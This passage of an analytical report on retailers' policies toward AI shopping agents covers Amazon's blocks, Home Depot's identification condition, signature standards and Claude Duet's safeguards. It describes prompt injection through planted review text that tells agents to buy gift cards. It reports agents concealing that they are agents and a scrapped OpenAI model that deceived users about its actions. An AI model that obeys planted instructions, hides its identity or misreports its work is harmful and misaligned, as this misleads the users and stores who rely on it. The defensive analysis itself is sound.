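Walmart's comparison could be especially misleading about who is responsible for the bill. Kohl's holds the main cardholder responsible for any charge on the account, and authorized users don't owe the balance, according to Fidelity's *Adding a joint account owner or authorized user*. Taken literally, the comparison would leave the customer paying for whatever the agent bought, but Walmart also says customers can use its normal returns process when an agent doesn't act as they intended.

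## Amazon's position: keep outside shopping agents off the site

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant Muse on September 20, 2026, within weeks of its release. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Amazon then blocked Muse itself and showed users a notice that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use.

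Amazon had given most of its reasons ten months earlier, in the dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser that led to a lawsuit.

### Amazon's reasons

In November 2025, Amazon said that apps that shop for customers at other companies' stores should "operate openly" and respect each company's decision whether to take part. It compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which work with airlines.

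The comparison with delivery apps has some force. When an app gets an order wrong, the restaurant has to deal with an angry customer it never spoke to. Amazon would be in the same position with an agent's order, because it packs the box, takes the return and answers the complaint. But some delivery apps listed restaurants without their agreement, and in 2020 California passed a law to stop the practice. This weakens the comparison as a description of how such businesses behave when no law constrains them, but it supports Amazon's view of what the rule should be, because the legislators sided with the restaurants.

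Amazon's best argument about protecting customers concerns security. In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted in the newsletter Educated Guesswork, Amazon warned that criminals can hijack an AI assistant built into a browser and use it to steal data. One method is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. Attackers could plant text in many places on Amazon, because outside sellers write product descriptions and customers write reviews. For example, a review of a phone case could tell AI assistants to buy a $100 gift card and send it to a certain email address. A person would ignore that line, but an agent might obey it while signed in to an account with a saved card and years of orders.

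This is a good reason to keep out browser agents that use a customer's full login, but a weaker reason to keep out all outside agents, because on a server like Walmart's, an agent misled by planted text could use only the tools the store offers. Amazon has no obligation to build such a server, and until it does, outside agents can shop at Amazon only through its website.

Amazon also objects to agents that don't identify themselves. It accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Amazon also claimed that Comet sometimes signed in to customers' accounts as if it were an ordinary Chrome browser, according to MEXC.

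A store has practical reasons to want agents to identify themselves. If a customer disputes a $300 order and Amazon's records show only a normal sign-in, its staff can't tell whether the customer, a thief or an agent placed it. Fraud checks also depend on how a customer usually behaves, and an agent that opens forty pages in a minute may look like a thief's program. But Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so its policy gives agent makers a reason to hide their agents. Amazon's demand for openness would be more persuasive if it let agents that complied shop on the site.

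Amazon's claim that Comet introduced errors in prices and delivery dates, reported by MEXC, is harder to assess. It is plausible, because an Amazon product page can show a one-time price, a lower subscription price and offers from several sellers, and the delivery date depends on the customer's address and membership. An agent could mistake the subscription price for the one-time price and tell a customer that a $24 bag of coffee costs $19. But the reports of Amazon's claim give no error rate, so it's impossible to know how common such errors were.

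Amazon's complaint about the shopping experience is the weakest of its arguments. In a statement carried by PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, Amazon said that Perplexity's agents show products that don't "broaden discovery", lack personalized recommendations and may not offer the fastest delivery. A slower delivery that the customer didn't choose is a real loss. But someone who sends an agent to reorder deodorant has presumably decided to do without discovery, and it isn't obvious why Amazon should overrule them. (Amazon has an interest of its own here, since it earns advertising income when people look at its pages.)

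### The conditions of use and the methods of blocking

Amazon's conditions of use have long barred visitors from "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools." That wording fits a program that copies thousands of listings better than one that buys coffee for a customer, although a browser agent also has to extract prices to compare them. MEXC reads the conditions more broadly, as also banning purchases made with automated tools.

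These conditions are a contract with the customer. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* that Amazon held in September that Muse's access would violate terms its customers had agreed to. On that view, a customer who sends Muse to Amazon breaks their agreement with the store, regardless of what Meta has agreed to.

*Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains why Amazon fell back on its conditions. A federal computer-fraud law looked much less promising after August 4, when an appeals court set aside an order Amazon had won against Perplexity. The other alternative was robots.txt, a public file listing the pages on a website that automated programs should leave alone. The file identifies programs by name, and Muse had no name for Amazon to list.

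Amazon had used robots.txt against other companies for more than a year. By the summer of 2025, it had restricted programs from Anthropic, Perplexity and Google's Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent, and in August it added Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Digiday. In November 2025, it extended the ban to ChatGPT-User, the program that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites, as Modern Retail (2025) reported. The entry for such a program takes two lines:

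`User-agent: ChatGPT-User`
`Disallow: /`

The slash stands for the whole site. But EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file is only a request, which isn't legally binding and which a program can ignore. The entries also cover much more than shopping. Some of the programs collect text for training AI models, and ChatGPT-User may only be looking up a price to answer a question.

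To enforce a ban, a site has to recognize an agent and refuse to serve it. The easiest clue is the name that browsers and other programs send with each request, but a program can send a false name. The site can also check the network address a request comes from. If an agent runs on its maker's computers, thousands of customers' requests may come from the same group of addresses, and the site can refuse them all. This fails when the agent runs inside a browser on the customer's own computer, because its requests come from the customer's address.

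The site then has to judge visitors by their behavior, such as how fast they move between pages or whether the mouse travels in a perfectly straight line. It can make a suspicious visitor solve a puzzle or sign in again, or it can refuse access. Stricter checks catch more agents but also annoy more people, including some whose disabilities lead them to navigate with software. Amazon doesn't seem to have disclosed which of these methods it used against Muse.

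### Alexa for Shopping

Amazon wants customers who like shopping with AI to use its own assistant. On May 13, 2026, it introduced Alexa for Shopping, replacing its earlier assistant, Rufus. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant appears by default in the search bar and answers some searches with product comparisons or suggestions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it can also edit shopping lists, change delivery instructions, explain a charge or refund, and pause a recurring delivery.

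Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made the case for keeping outside agents off the site on October 29, eight days after Walmart's announcement. He told analysts that few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to the retailer. He argued that Amazon's own assistant already has the customer's purchase history, address and payment details.

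Jassy is right that a customer's purchase history and saved card help an assistant, but the store doesn't have to own the assistant to provide that help. Walmart uses the purchase history to help Muse find a customer's usual bread, and charges the saved card, without giving Muse either record. Even if the block ended, Muse wouldn't have this help at Amazon unless Amazon built something similar. Amazon could therefore fix part of what Jassy criticizes.

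He and Meta also seem to disagree about how many people shop this way. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that over a quarter of the people using Muse shopped with it and that their average purchase exceeded $200. With about 10 million users, that suggests about 2.5 million shoppers. Both men may be right, since that is a lot for an app less than two months old but very few compared with the number of Amazon customers.

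Amazon's figures for its own shopping assistant are hard to interpret. It reported that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months, but the assistant had existed under that name for less than six months, so the count presumably includes Rufus. Interactions grew 570% in a year, but moving the assistant into the search bar would have raised that number even if customers liked it no better. American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order. That could be because it helps them find things, or because they consult it about more expensive purchases, such as a stroller, and not when they reorder dog food.

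### Buy for Me

Amazon also runs an agent that shops at other companies' stores. It began testing Buy for Me in April 2025, together with a program called Shop Direct that shows Amazon's customers products it doesn't sell itself. A purchase works roughly like this:

1. The customer searches in Amazon's app and sees, among the results, a lamp that only the lamp maker's own website sells.
2. The customer taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, the card and the total on a page in Amazon's app.
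3. Amazon's agent goes to the lamp maker's website and fills in the checkout form with the customer's name, address and payment details.
4. The lamp maker ships the lamp and handles any return.

Steps 3 and 4 are very close to what Muse would do at Amazon. In both cases, one company's AI program goes through another company's checkout for a customer, and the second company does the rest of the work.

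Small merchants gave the charge of inconsistency a concrete example in January 2026, when they complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them. Some received orders for goods that were out of stock, although Amazon itself accuses other firms' agents of getting product details wrong. Amazon replied that the programs help customers discover brands and help businesses reach new buyers, and that any business can opt out by email. In November, *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026) still raised questions about who has rights to the merchants' data and how much oversight merchants get.

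Amazon's reply has some merit. Amazon says an agent should respect a store's decision about whether to take part. If Amazon removes every merchant who asks, it follows that principle, unlike Perplexity and Meta, which by Amazon's account kept going after it told them to stop.

Amazon requires outside agents to get permission before they shop on its site, but its own Buy for Me includes merchants until they object. A two-person stationery shop may not learn that it is taking part until a strange order arrives, and it has no legal department to write to Amazon. The charge of inconsistency would mostly disappear if Amazon listed only merchants who had signed up. Amazon could instead allow outside agents on its site until it objects, but this would change little because it has already opted out.

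### Whether Amazon admits any outside agent

Amazon does let sellers use an outside AI tool with its store. On September 23, three days after it blocked Muse, Amazon announced a test version of a plugin that brings a seller's Amazon data into Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). So Amazon is willing to connect an outside company's AI to private account data when it builds the connection itself.

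Amazon also has rules for sellers' agents. Its *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* added an Agent Policy to the contract that sellers sign. FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon* reports that from that date all AI agents must identify themselves to get data from the site. The matching date suggests that this requirement comes from the sellers' policy, which would not give shoppers' agents access to the site.

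Amazon hasn't publicly named any outside agent that may buy on its site for shoppers, and it doesn't seem to have published criteria for approving one. Jassy has sounded more open to outside agents, saying on the October call that Amazon expects to work with "horizontal agents", his term for assistants such as Muse that shop at many stores, though he thinks Alexa for Shopping will remain the main one. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still listed Amazon among the retailers blocking agents on November 10. A week later, at a conference held by the news company Semafor, Jassy said that Amazon had not permanently ruled out outside agents and might admit those that give customers a good experience, according to IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site.

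Amazon's position may not have changed much, so this may not be a response to Walmart. In November 2025, CX Dive already took the Perplexity lawsuit as a sign that Amazon wanted to work with outside agents on its own terms rather than reject them all. Amazon still hasn't specified those terms. "A good experience" could mean correct prices and few returns, which an agent maker could measure and work toward, or Amazon could decide what it means the next time Meta asks.

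## Home Depot's position: admit agents that say who they are and whom they act for

Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, will admit AI agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, according to Angie Brown, its chief information officer. PYMNTS reported on October 29, 2026 that Home Depot was in talks with Meta about how Muse should meet this condition, but no agreement has been reported yet. Home Depot doesn't seem to have published the rule or explained how an agent would prove either identity.

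In January, Brown told CX Dive at the National Retail Federation's trade show that Home Depot was acting now to learn what customers respond to, rather than waiting to see how AI developed. The podcast Omni Talk Retail, which interviewed her at the same show, described her plan as learning on several partners' platforms at once. A general condition suits that plan better than an exclusive deal because any agent maker can try to meet it.

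She wasn't necessarily expecting agents to buy without supervision. The podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club described Home Depot as resisting the hype about fully autonomous shopping. Home Depot was also building its own AI tools. In January, Google Cloud (2026) announced that the two companies were introducing agents to advise homeowners on projects and manage contractors' material orders.

### Why a store would want to know both

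Muse, Meta's AI agent, might well have failed Home Depot's test in September. *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a trial of Muse on a website Loosemore had built, which tells British households when the council will collect their bins. A friend in the United States asked Muse for the collection dates at his brother's house. The site had an MCP server that Muse could have used, but Muse clicked through the pages made for people and didn't disclose that it was an agent. This was one request to one small site, and Meta may have changed Muse since. The result should worry Walmart too, because it suggests that an agent may ignore a server that a store has built for agents.

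According to PPC Land, Muse runs on its own virtual machine, opens its own browser there and pays with a card generated for each purchase. This protects the customer's real card number. But the store sees an unfamiliar visitor with a card it has never seen before, which is also what a thief's program might look like. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Needs Strong Verification to Unlock Safe, Scalable Commerce* describes the same problem for merchants, who can't easily distinguish an agent with a customer's consent from a program attempting fraud. In Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense*, Muse appears as an example of a good agent that doesn't disclose itself. (Arkose Labs sells protection against bots, so it benefits when stores worry about this.)

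If Muse identified itself, Home Depot wouldn't have to guess. Brown's condition also gives Meta a reason to cooperate, because Home Depot promises to admit agents that identify themselves, while Amazon can block them. But that reason is weak if an agent that hides its identity can buy a drill just as easily. Home Depot would have to turn away some unidentified agents or treat identified ones better, perhaps by sparing them the puzzles that websites use to stop bots.

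Knowing who the customer is also helps a store with discounts and returns. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, warns that a store can't apply loyalty discounts or make recommendations from past purchases if every agent visit is anonymous. A contractor who sends an agent to buy 60 sheets of drywall would want any trade discount and a record of the order in the company's files. If someone returns a faucet without a receipt and the order has no name on it, a card number that Muse used only once may not help the cashier find the sale.

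Home Depot is concerned about returns because it wants to remain the merchant of record, the company that formally makes the sale and is normally responsible for refunds. Brown called this "key for us", according to CX Dive.

A group of large banks also wants this information. Loosemore quotes the first of the group's published principles for purchases through agents, which is that everyone involved should know when an agent is taking part and whom it is acting for.

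The customer may lose some privacy, though. Anyone can look up the price of a drill on Home Depot's website without giving a name, but people who shop through agents couldn't do so if the agent had to name its customer first. Mastercard lists personalized pricing among the benefits of recognizing customers, and a personalized price could be higher as well as lower. Home Depot could avoid much of this by asking for the agent's identity from the start and the customer's only at checkout, when it needs a name and address anyway. Brown's condition, as PYMNTS reported it, doesn't specify when the agent must name the customer.

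### Between Walmart's server and Amazon's refusal

All three retailers want agents to be open about what they are, but they disagree about what an agent should get in return for identifying itself. In International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (December 3, 2026), Amazon repeated that apps such as Muse should operate openly, but it was still keeping Muse out.

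| | Walmart | Home Depot | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Agents that Walmart has approved, starting with Muse | Agents that identify themselves and their customer | No outside shopping agent that Amazon has named |
| By what route | The Gateway, an MCP server | Not announced, but probably the ordinary website | None |
| What they may see | Products, prices and the cart, but not card details or the full order history | Not announced | Nothing, where the block works |
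| Who sets the limits | The customer sets approvals and spending, and Walmart sets the conduct rules | Not announced | Amazon, through its conditions of use |

Muse would most likely shop at Home Depot through the retailer's website, because it can already shop that way and Home Depot hasn't announced a server for outside agents.

Home Depot's condition could be much easier for a small agent maker to meet than Walmart's. A company with two engineers could follow a published technical rule without knowing anyone at Home Depot, whereas it has to wait for an invitation from Walmart. This advantage is mostly hypothetical so far, because Home Depot is discussing with Meta how Muse should identify itself and hasn't published a rule that small companies could follow.

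These talks differ from how Meta first dealt with Amazon. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it in advance that Muse would visit its store, as James reported in *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience* (2026).

The main weakness of Home Depot's approach is that identifying an agent doesn't restrict it. If Muse signs in to Home Depot's website with a customer's password, it has none of the limits that the Gateway's tools impose at Walmart. Home Depot would know which agent had changed a delivery address, but only after the change. It could prevent such changes by closing some pages to identified agents, or by building a server with limited tools. Either would make its system more like Walmart's.

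### How an agent can prove its identity

A digital signature is much harder to fake than the name a program sends with each request. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses signatures to identify agents and other automated visitors. Home Depot hasn't announced that it will use Web Bot Auth, but the method would let Muse prove its identity.

The method uses two linked keys, which are long strings of data. The agent maker keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that matches the public key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature.

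Suppose Meta adopts Web Bot Auth and Muse wants to open a page of cordless drills at homedepot.com:

1. Meta has already created the two keys and published the public key in a file at a standard address on its own website.
2. Meta's software prepares a short text containing the name of the site, homedepot.com, the time, an identifier for the key, and an expiry time, perhaps one minute later.
3. The software uses the private key to compute a signature for that text. If anyone changes even one character of the text, the signature will no longer match.
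4. Muse requests the page. It attaches the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address where Meta publishes its key.
5. Home Depot's server gets the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier. It reconstructs the text from the request, checks the signature and makes sure that it hasn't expired.
6. If the signature is valid, Home Depot applies whatever rule it has set for Muse. If the signature is missing or wrong, it can refuse the request or treat the visitor as unidentified.

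A thief who only claims to be Muse will fail at step 5. Copying a real signature doesn't help much either. The owner of a fake tool store could save a request from Muse and forward it to Home Depot, but Home Depot's server will reject it because the signed text contains the fake store's address.

Signing is simplest for an agent that runs on its maker's computers, because the private key never has to leave them. If the agent runs in a browser on the customer's computer, the maker can't safely store the key there, because someone could extract it and impersonate the agent. The browser would have to ask the maker's server to sign each request.

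#### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) in October 2025, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, an independent comparison of agent standards. TAP applies the same kind of signature to shopping. The signed text includes the page the agent wants, a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a random number that the store should accept only once. If a thief copies a signed request and resends it before the signature expires, the store can still reject it.

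The other difference is who vouches for the agent. With Web Bot Auth alone, a store can confirm which company sent a request, but it still has to decide whether to trust that company. Under TAP, Visa approves agents and makes their public keys available to merchants. This would help a small hardware store that has never heard of most agent makers. It would also make Visa a gatekeeper, and an agent maker that Visa rejected could have the same complaint as one that Walmart rejected.

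These signatures protect Home Depot from agents impersonating Muse, but Muse could still be deceived by a site impersonating Home Depot. Visa argues that people will trust shopping through agents only if the seller's identity is clear, as well as the user's and the agent's.

### A valid signature on the wrong order

Suppose a customer asks Muse for two gallons of white exterior paint, and Muse orders interior paint by mistake. Home Depot finds a valid signature on every request. The signatures are good evidence that the requests came from Meta's agent and that nobody altered the signed text, but they provide no evidence of what the customer wanted.

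Prompt injection causes the same problem, because an order that Muse places in response to a planted instruction will also carry a valid signature. Home Depot would at least know which company to contact, and it could suspend Muse without shutting out other agents. It would have less information if a thief stole the private key, because the thief could pass as Muse at any store that checks signatures until Meta withdrew the matching public key.

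Home Depot also can't assume that a visitor without a signature is a person, so it would still have to judge those visitors by their behavior.

A signature that identifies Muse doesn't identify the customer, so Home Depot needs something more for that part of Brown's condition. There are several ways to provide it, and they aren't equally reliable:

- Muse could enter the customer's name and email address at checkout. This is easy, but Home Depot would have to trust Muse that the customer had agreed to the purchase.
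- A card network could supply the identity. Mastercard describes its own agent payment service, and those of Visa and American Express, as sending a token that identifies the customer along with the agent's request. A store that recognizes the token can connect the order to an existing account.
- The customer could sign in to Home Depot and authorize Muse there through OAuth. This seems the most reliable, because Home Depot gets the permission from the customer directly. It also resembles what Walmart does, and Home Depot could attach limits to the permission.

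Meta may prefer a general standard to a separate arrangement with Home Depot. On October 9, Meta's partner Sierra, an AI company, shared a draft standard that covers which customer sent an agent and whether the agent may change anything in the customer's account, according to poppy.md. Checking those permissions wouldn't have caught the paint mistake, because the customer had authorized Muse to buy paint.

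## The agent makers' position, and what Anthropic launched the same day

Walmart, Amazon and Home Depot assume that a store decides who may shop on its site. The companies that make agents argue that anyone who may shop at a store may also choose a helper, and that the store should treat the helper as it treats the customer. Perplexity has pressed this argument much harder than Meta or OpenAI.

### Perplexity's argument

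Perplexity made its case in a blog post in November 2025, after Amazon told it to keep its Comet browser out of the store. It accused Amazon of trying to stop people from shopping with "their own AI assistants" and of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The customer is allowed to shop at the store.
2. The customer may use any tool or helper to do it.
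3. The agent follows the customer's instructions and does nothing that the customer couldn't do.
4. So the agent has the customer's permission to be there, and the store has no separate right to refuse it.

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to dig.watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. This view has some technical support because a browser agent acts as the user, as Educated Guesswork explains. No store would object if a man with a broken arm asked his daughter to click through his grocery order, and Perplexity's view is, in effect, that nothing important changes when software does the clicking.

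The second step is open to doubt, because people can't always pass on a permission they have. A gym member, for example, can't lend their card to a friend. Perplexity could answer that the gym loses a membership fee, whereas Amazon gets the full price of whatever Comet buys. Perplexity did make a similar commercial argument, writing that Amazon grew by offering good products at low prices with fast delivery, and that shopping through agents is the next stage of that promise, so "Perplexity demands the right to offer it." SiliconANGLE (2025) doubted that Amazon would accept this, since it would lose advertising income and the chance to sell customers something more expensive. A company can also turn down business that would be good for it, so the commercial argument doesn't establish a right.

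An agent that inherits the customer's permissions should inherit the customer's obligations too, and Amazon's customers have accepted its conditions of use. Amazon wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on October 31 that those conditions include terms requiring agents to act transparently (Amazon, 2025). So Perplexity also needs to argue that a store shouldn't be able to set such conditions or that these ones are unreasonable. The courts have not settled whether the law supports Perplexity. Amazon won an order against Comet and then lost it on appeal.

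The third step, which has the most to do with AI, assumes that the agent is faithful to the customer. The daughter might buy the wrong milk, but she probably wouldn't lie about it. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI didn't put that model into its shopping agent, but a store told to treat the agent as the customer can fairly ask how often the agent does what the customer wants.

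#### Whether a helper has to identify itself

Perplexity and Amazon had been arguing about disclosure for months before the lawsuit. Amazon says it noticed Comet's shopping in early August 2025 and contacted Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, to explain that agents had to identify themselves as agents. Perplexity refused, and Amazon introduced a security measure to restrict Comet.

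Comet may have had an innocent reason for using Chrome's name, which Amazon treated as concealment. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome also uses, and other browsers built on it commonly send Chrome's name so that websites display properly. But Amazon can't tell from the name whether a person or a program is clicking, which is what it wanted to know.

If the agent's visit is simply the customer's visit, as Perplexity argues, the agent has nothing to disclose. This seems the least attractive part of Perplexity's argument. Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so the disagreement about disclosure is mostly about blocking.

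### How Meta and OpenAI differ from Perplexity

Meta built Muse on much the same principle but has argued for it less. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch announcement, says the user controls the agent and chooses what it may access. Stores have no part in that decision. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and pay with a single-use card number, so it can shop at most stores without asking them. When Amazon asked Meta to take its store out of Muse, Meta refused.

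But Meta also negotiates with stores. Muse was the first agent to buy through Walmart's Gateway, and Meta is discussing with Home Depot how Muse should identify itself. If Perplexity were right, neither arrangement would be necessary. Meta seems to want to shop everywhere by default and to accept a store's terms when it gets something in return, such as a connection that works better than clicking through the store's website.

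Muse may be the customer's helper, but a store that deals with it is also dealing with another business. Muse is free for most uses, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to the same account of OpenAI's Dev Day. That commission gives Meta a reason to want customers to buy something and, if only some stores pay it, to favor those stores. This doesn't show that Muse steers anyone, and human personal shoppers often work on commission too.

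OpenAI asks less of stores. On November 13, 2026, it released a payment service for its agents, and *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asked websites to make sure that "agents are not inadvertently blocked". That request doesn't cover stores that block agents on purpose, so OpenAI avoided the argument that Perplexity had with Amazon. OpenAI also published guidance for businesses and built the service with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, so that stores can take the payments through systems they already have. This approach helps with stores that are willing or undecided, but not with a store like Amazon, which has already restricted OpenAI's agents.

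Anthropic does not seem to have taken a public position on whether a store may turn an agent away.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic previewed Claude Duet on October 21, 2026, the day Walmart announced the Gateway. An AFP story carried by The Straits Times described Duet as an agent that works in the background across a person's apps and can buy things online with their approval. The headline was less accurate. It said Walmart was launching tools for agents that shop "as Anthropic launches its own", which could lead readers to take Duet for a shopping agent.

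According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the company built Duet for professionals and small business owners who have more to do than they can keep track of. Each morning it sends a short summary of what needs attention in the user's connected apps. It checks those apps during the day and messages the user when something comes up. Users can also give it tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, preparing a sales forecast or building a web app. Duet runs on a computer in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's phone is off.

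It can use more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, which link it to services such as Gmail, Slack, QuickBooks and Docusign. It can also connect to Shopify, but that connection is probably more useful to this audience for running a shop than for buying from one.

The sample conversation on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, suggests how buying fits into Duet's work. The user owns a chain of cafés and is about to open one in Chicago. Duet has filled in the county's health permit form and asks the owner to approve the $640 fee. The owner approves it in Link, Stripe's payment service, and Duet then asks the county for an inspection date. In the same conversation, it drafts refunds for 27 wrong delivery orders and prepares the owner for a meeting with investors. The payment is one step in opening the café and involves no price comparison.

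#### Duet's safeguards

Duet must show the user its plan and wait for approval before it makes a payment, sends a message, signs a document or deletes something. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reports that Duet is not allowed to trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. Anthropic presumably bans these transactions because mistakes in them are expensive and hard to undo.

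Suppose the café owner asks Duet to order a $180 coffee grinder. Anthropic has described the safeguards only in outline, but most steps before payment, such as opening a supplier's website, don't need the owner's approval. Instead, a second program, called a classifier, judges each action Duet proposes. Anthropic already uses this classifier in Claude Code, its programming tool, to stop the AI model from taking steps the user didn't ask for.

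The classifier is most useful when something has misled the model. If planted text on the supplier's website leads Duet to try to buy a gift card, the classifier should detect that this doesn't match the owner's request for a grinder. It is much less likely to detect that a grinder is too small for a café, because buying a grinder was the task. The owner has to catch that mistake when the payment request arrives.

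If the supplier requires an account, Duet can sign in without directly seeing the password or sign-in token. Usually, a separate part of the system stores the password and adds it to the request after the model has written the request. A planted instruction to reveal the password would then fail because the model doesn't have it. Duet could still do damage once signed in, so the other safeguards remain necessary.

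Another classifier checks Duet's messages for leaks of sensitive information. This check matters more for Duet than for an agent that only shops, because Duet reads the owner's email and writes to other people. Anthropic also had an outside firm try to break into the system, and pays researchers who report weaknesses.

Anthropic admits that the safeguards aren't perfect. It warns that Duet may misunderstand a conversation and that emails and web pages can contain hidden instructions. Users also can't yet watch Duet's browser or take control of it. This is a drawback for shopping because Duet's owner may see a request to pay $180 for a grinder without having seen that the page offered a better one for $150, or that the seller doesn't accept returns.

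Approval also protects people only if they read what they approve. Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests, according to Techlicious, and Anthropic has warned of "approval fatigue". Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure doesn't show how many people had stopped reading.

#### Who can use it

Duet is available only to Claude Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, who have to join a waitlist. Anthropic is sending invitations in waves and has excluded Team and Enterprise customers for now. Duet works on iOS, Android and Claude's website.

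Duet has no extra charge during the preview, and Anthropic hasn't announced what it will cost afterward. Duet's work counts toward the same usage limits as ordinary chats with Claude. Shao (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* that its background checks use up part of that allowance even when the user sends nothing. Anthropic therefore has Duet check accounts every few hours rather than constantly.

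Anthropic doesn't appear to have opened Duet any further by early December. In October it gave no date for a wider release.

### Duet beside Muse and Dots

Duet's two main rivals were already available when Anthropic announced it, and both have spread since. Meta launched Muse on September 8. Zuckerberg said in October that about a quarter of Muse's roughly 10 million users were active each day. Muse reached the UK in November and the European Union in December, where Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using it to book a ski weekend or find handmade Christmas gifts.

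OpenAI released Dots on September 29. Each dot is an agent with its own cloud computer and browser, and it can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI first offered dots only on its more expensive plans. On December 2, it made them available on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide and opened them to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

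| | Claude Duet | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 21, 2026 (preview) | September 8, 2026 | September 29, 2026 |
| Who can use it in December | Invited Pro and Max subscribers in the US | The public in the US, Canada, the UK and the EU | ChatGPT subscribers on Plus and higher plans, worldwide |
| Price | Part of the Claude plan | Free for most uses | Part of the ChatGPT plan |
| Before it buys | Shows the planned payment and waits for approval | Asks the user | Shows the items and total, then asks for a security check such as a fingerprint |

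All three companies ask before a purchase, but OpenAI's check is the hardest to skip. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. A dot can't supply the scan, so one that has misunderstood its instructions can't approve the purchase itself. Duet's sample payment has a similar safeguard, because the café owner approves it in Link rather than in the chat. OpenAI launched the wallet only for Pro subscribers in the United States, so many of the people who gained a dot in December may not be able to use it. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more of the buying to their agents over time.

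Meta's rule leaves more room for exceptions. At Muse's American launch, Meta listed purchases among the sensitive actions that Muse checks with the user first, much as it later did in the UK. But Meta's executives worried that people who have to approve every small action will start approving without thinking, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse can therefore do low-risk tasks that the user has already authorized, and users can limit a permission to one service, one transaction or a period of time. Letting Muse place small Walmart orders without asking would fit that system, though Meta doesn't seem to have confirmed that it allows this.

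Meta's Muse also has a second program, Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Like Duet, Muse works without seeing the user's passwords. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check for dots as well. So the safeguards Anthropic announced for Duet are sensible but similar to those of its rivals. Duet differs more in its audience and its small preview.

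### Whether Duet can buy at Walmart

Duet and the Gateway launched on the same day, and the Gateway uses MCP, which Anthropic created. But neither Anthropic nor Walmart has announced that the companies have a commercial tie or that Duet can buy through the Gateway.

The shared protocol is weak evidence of a connection, because MCP is an open standard and Walmart could build its server without a deal with Anthropic. Anthropic created MCP, but that doesn't get its agent into the Gateway. Walmart decides which agents to admit, and Muse is the only one it is known to have admitted.

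Duet could probably connect to the Gateway without much new software, since Claude already uses MCP to reach other services. It would still need Walmart's approval, and each customer would have to link their account. Small business owners might well want this, because the Gateway also covers Sam's Club, where many of them buy supplies in bulk. A café owner could have Duet reorder milk and paper cups while it handles the week's other paperwork.

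Until then, Duet could try Walmart's ordinary website through its browser. Walmart's conduct rules for agents would apply there, and Walmart could block Duet.

If Walmart admits Duet, a Walmart spending limit would make little difference at first, because Anthropic would still require the customer to approve every payment.

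## Does a customer's permission entitle an agent to use a store's site?

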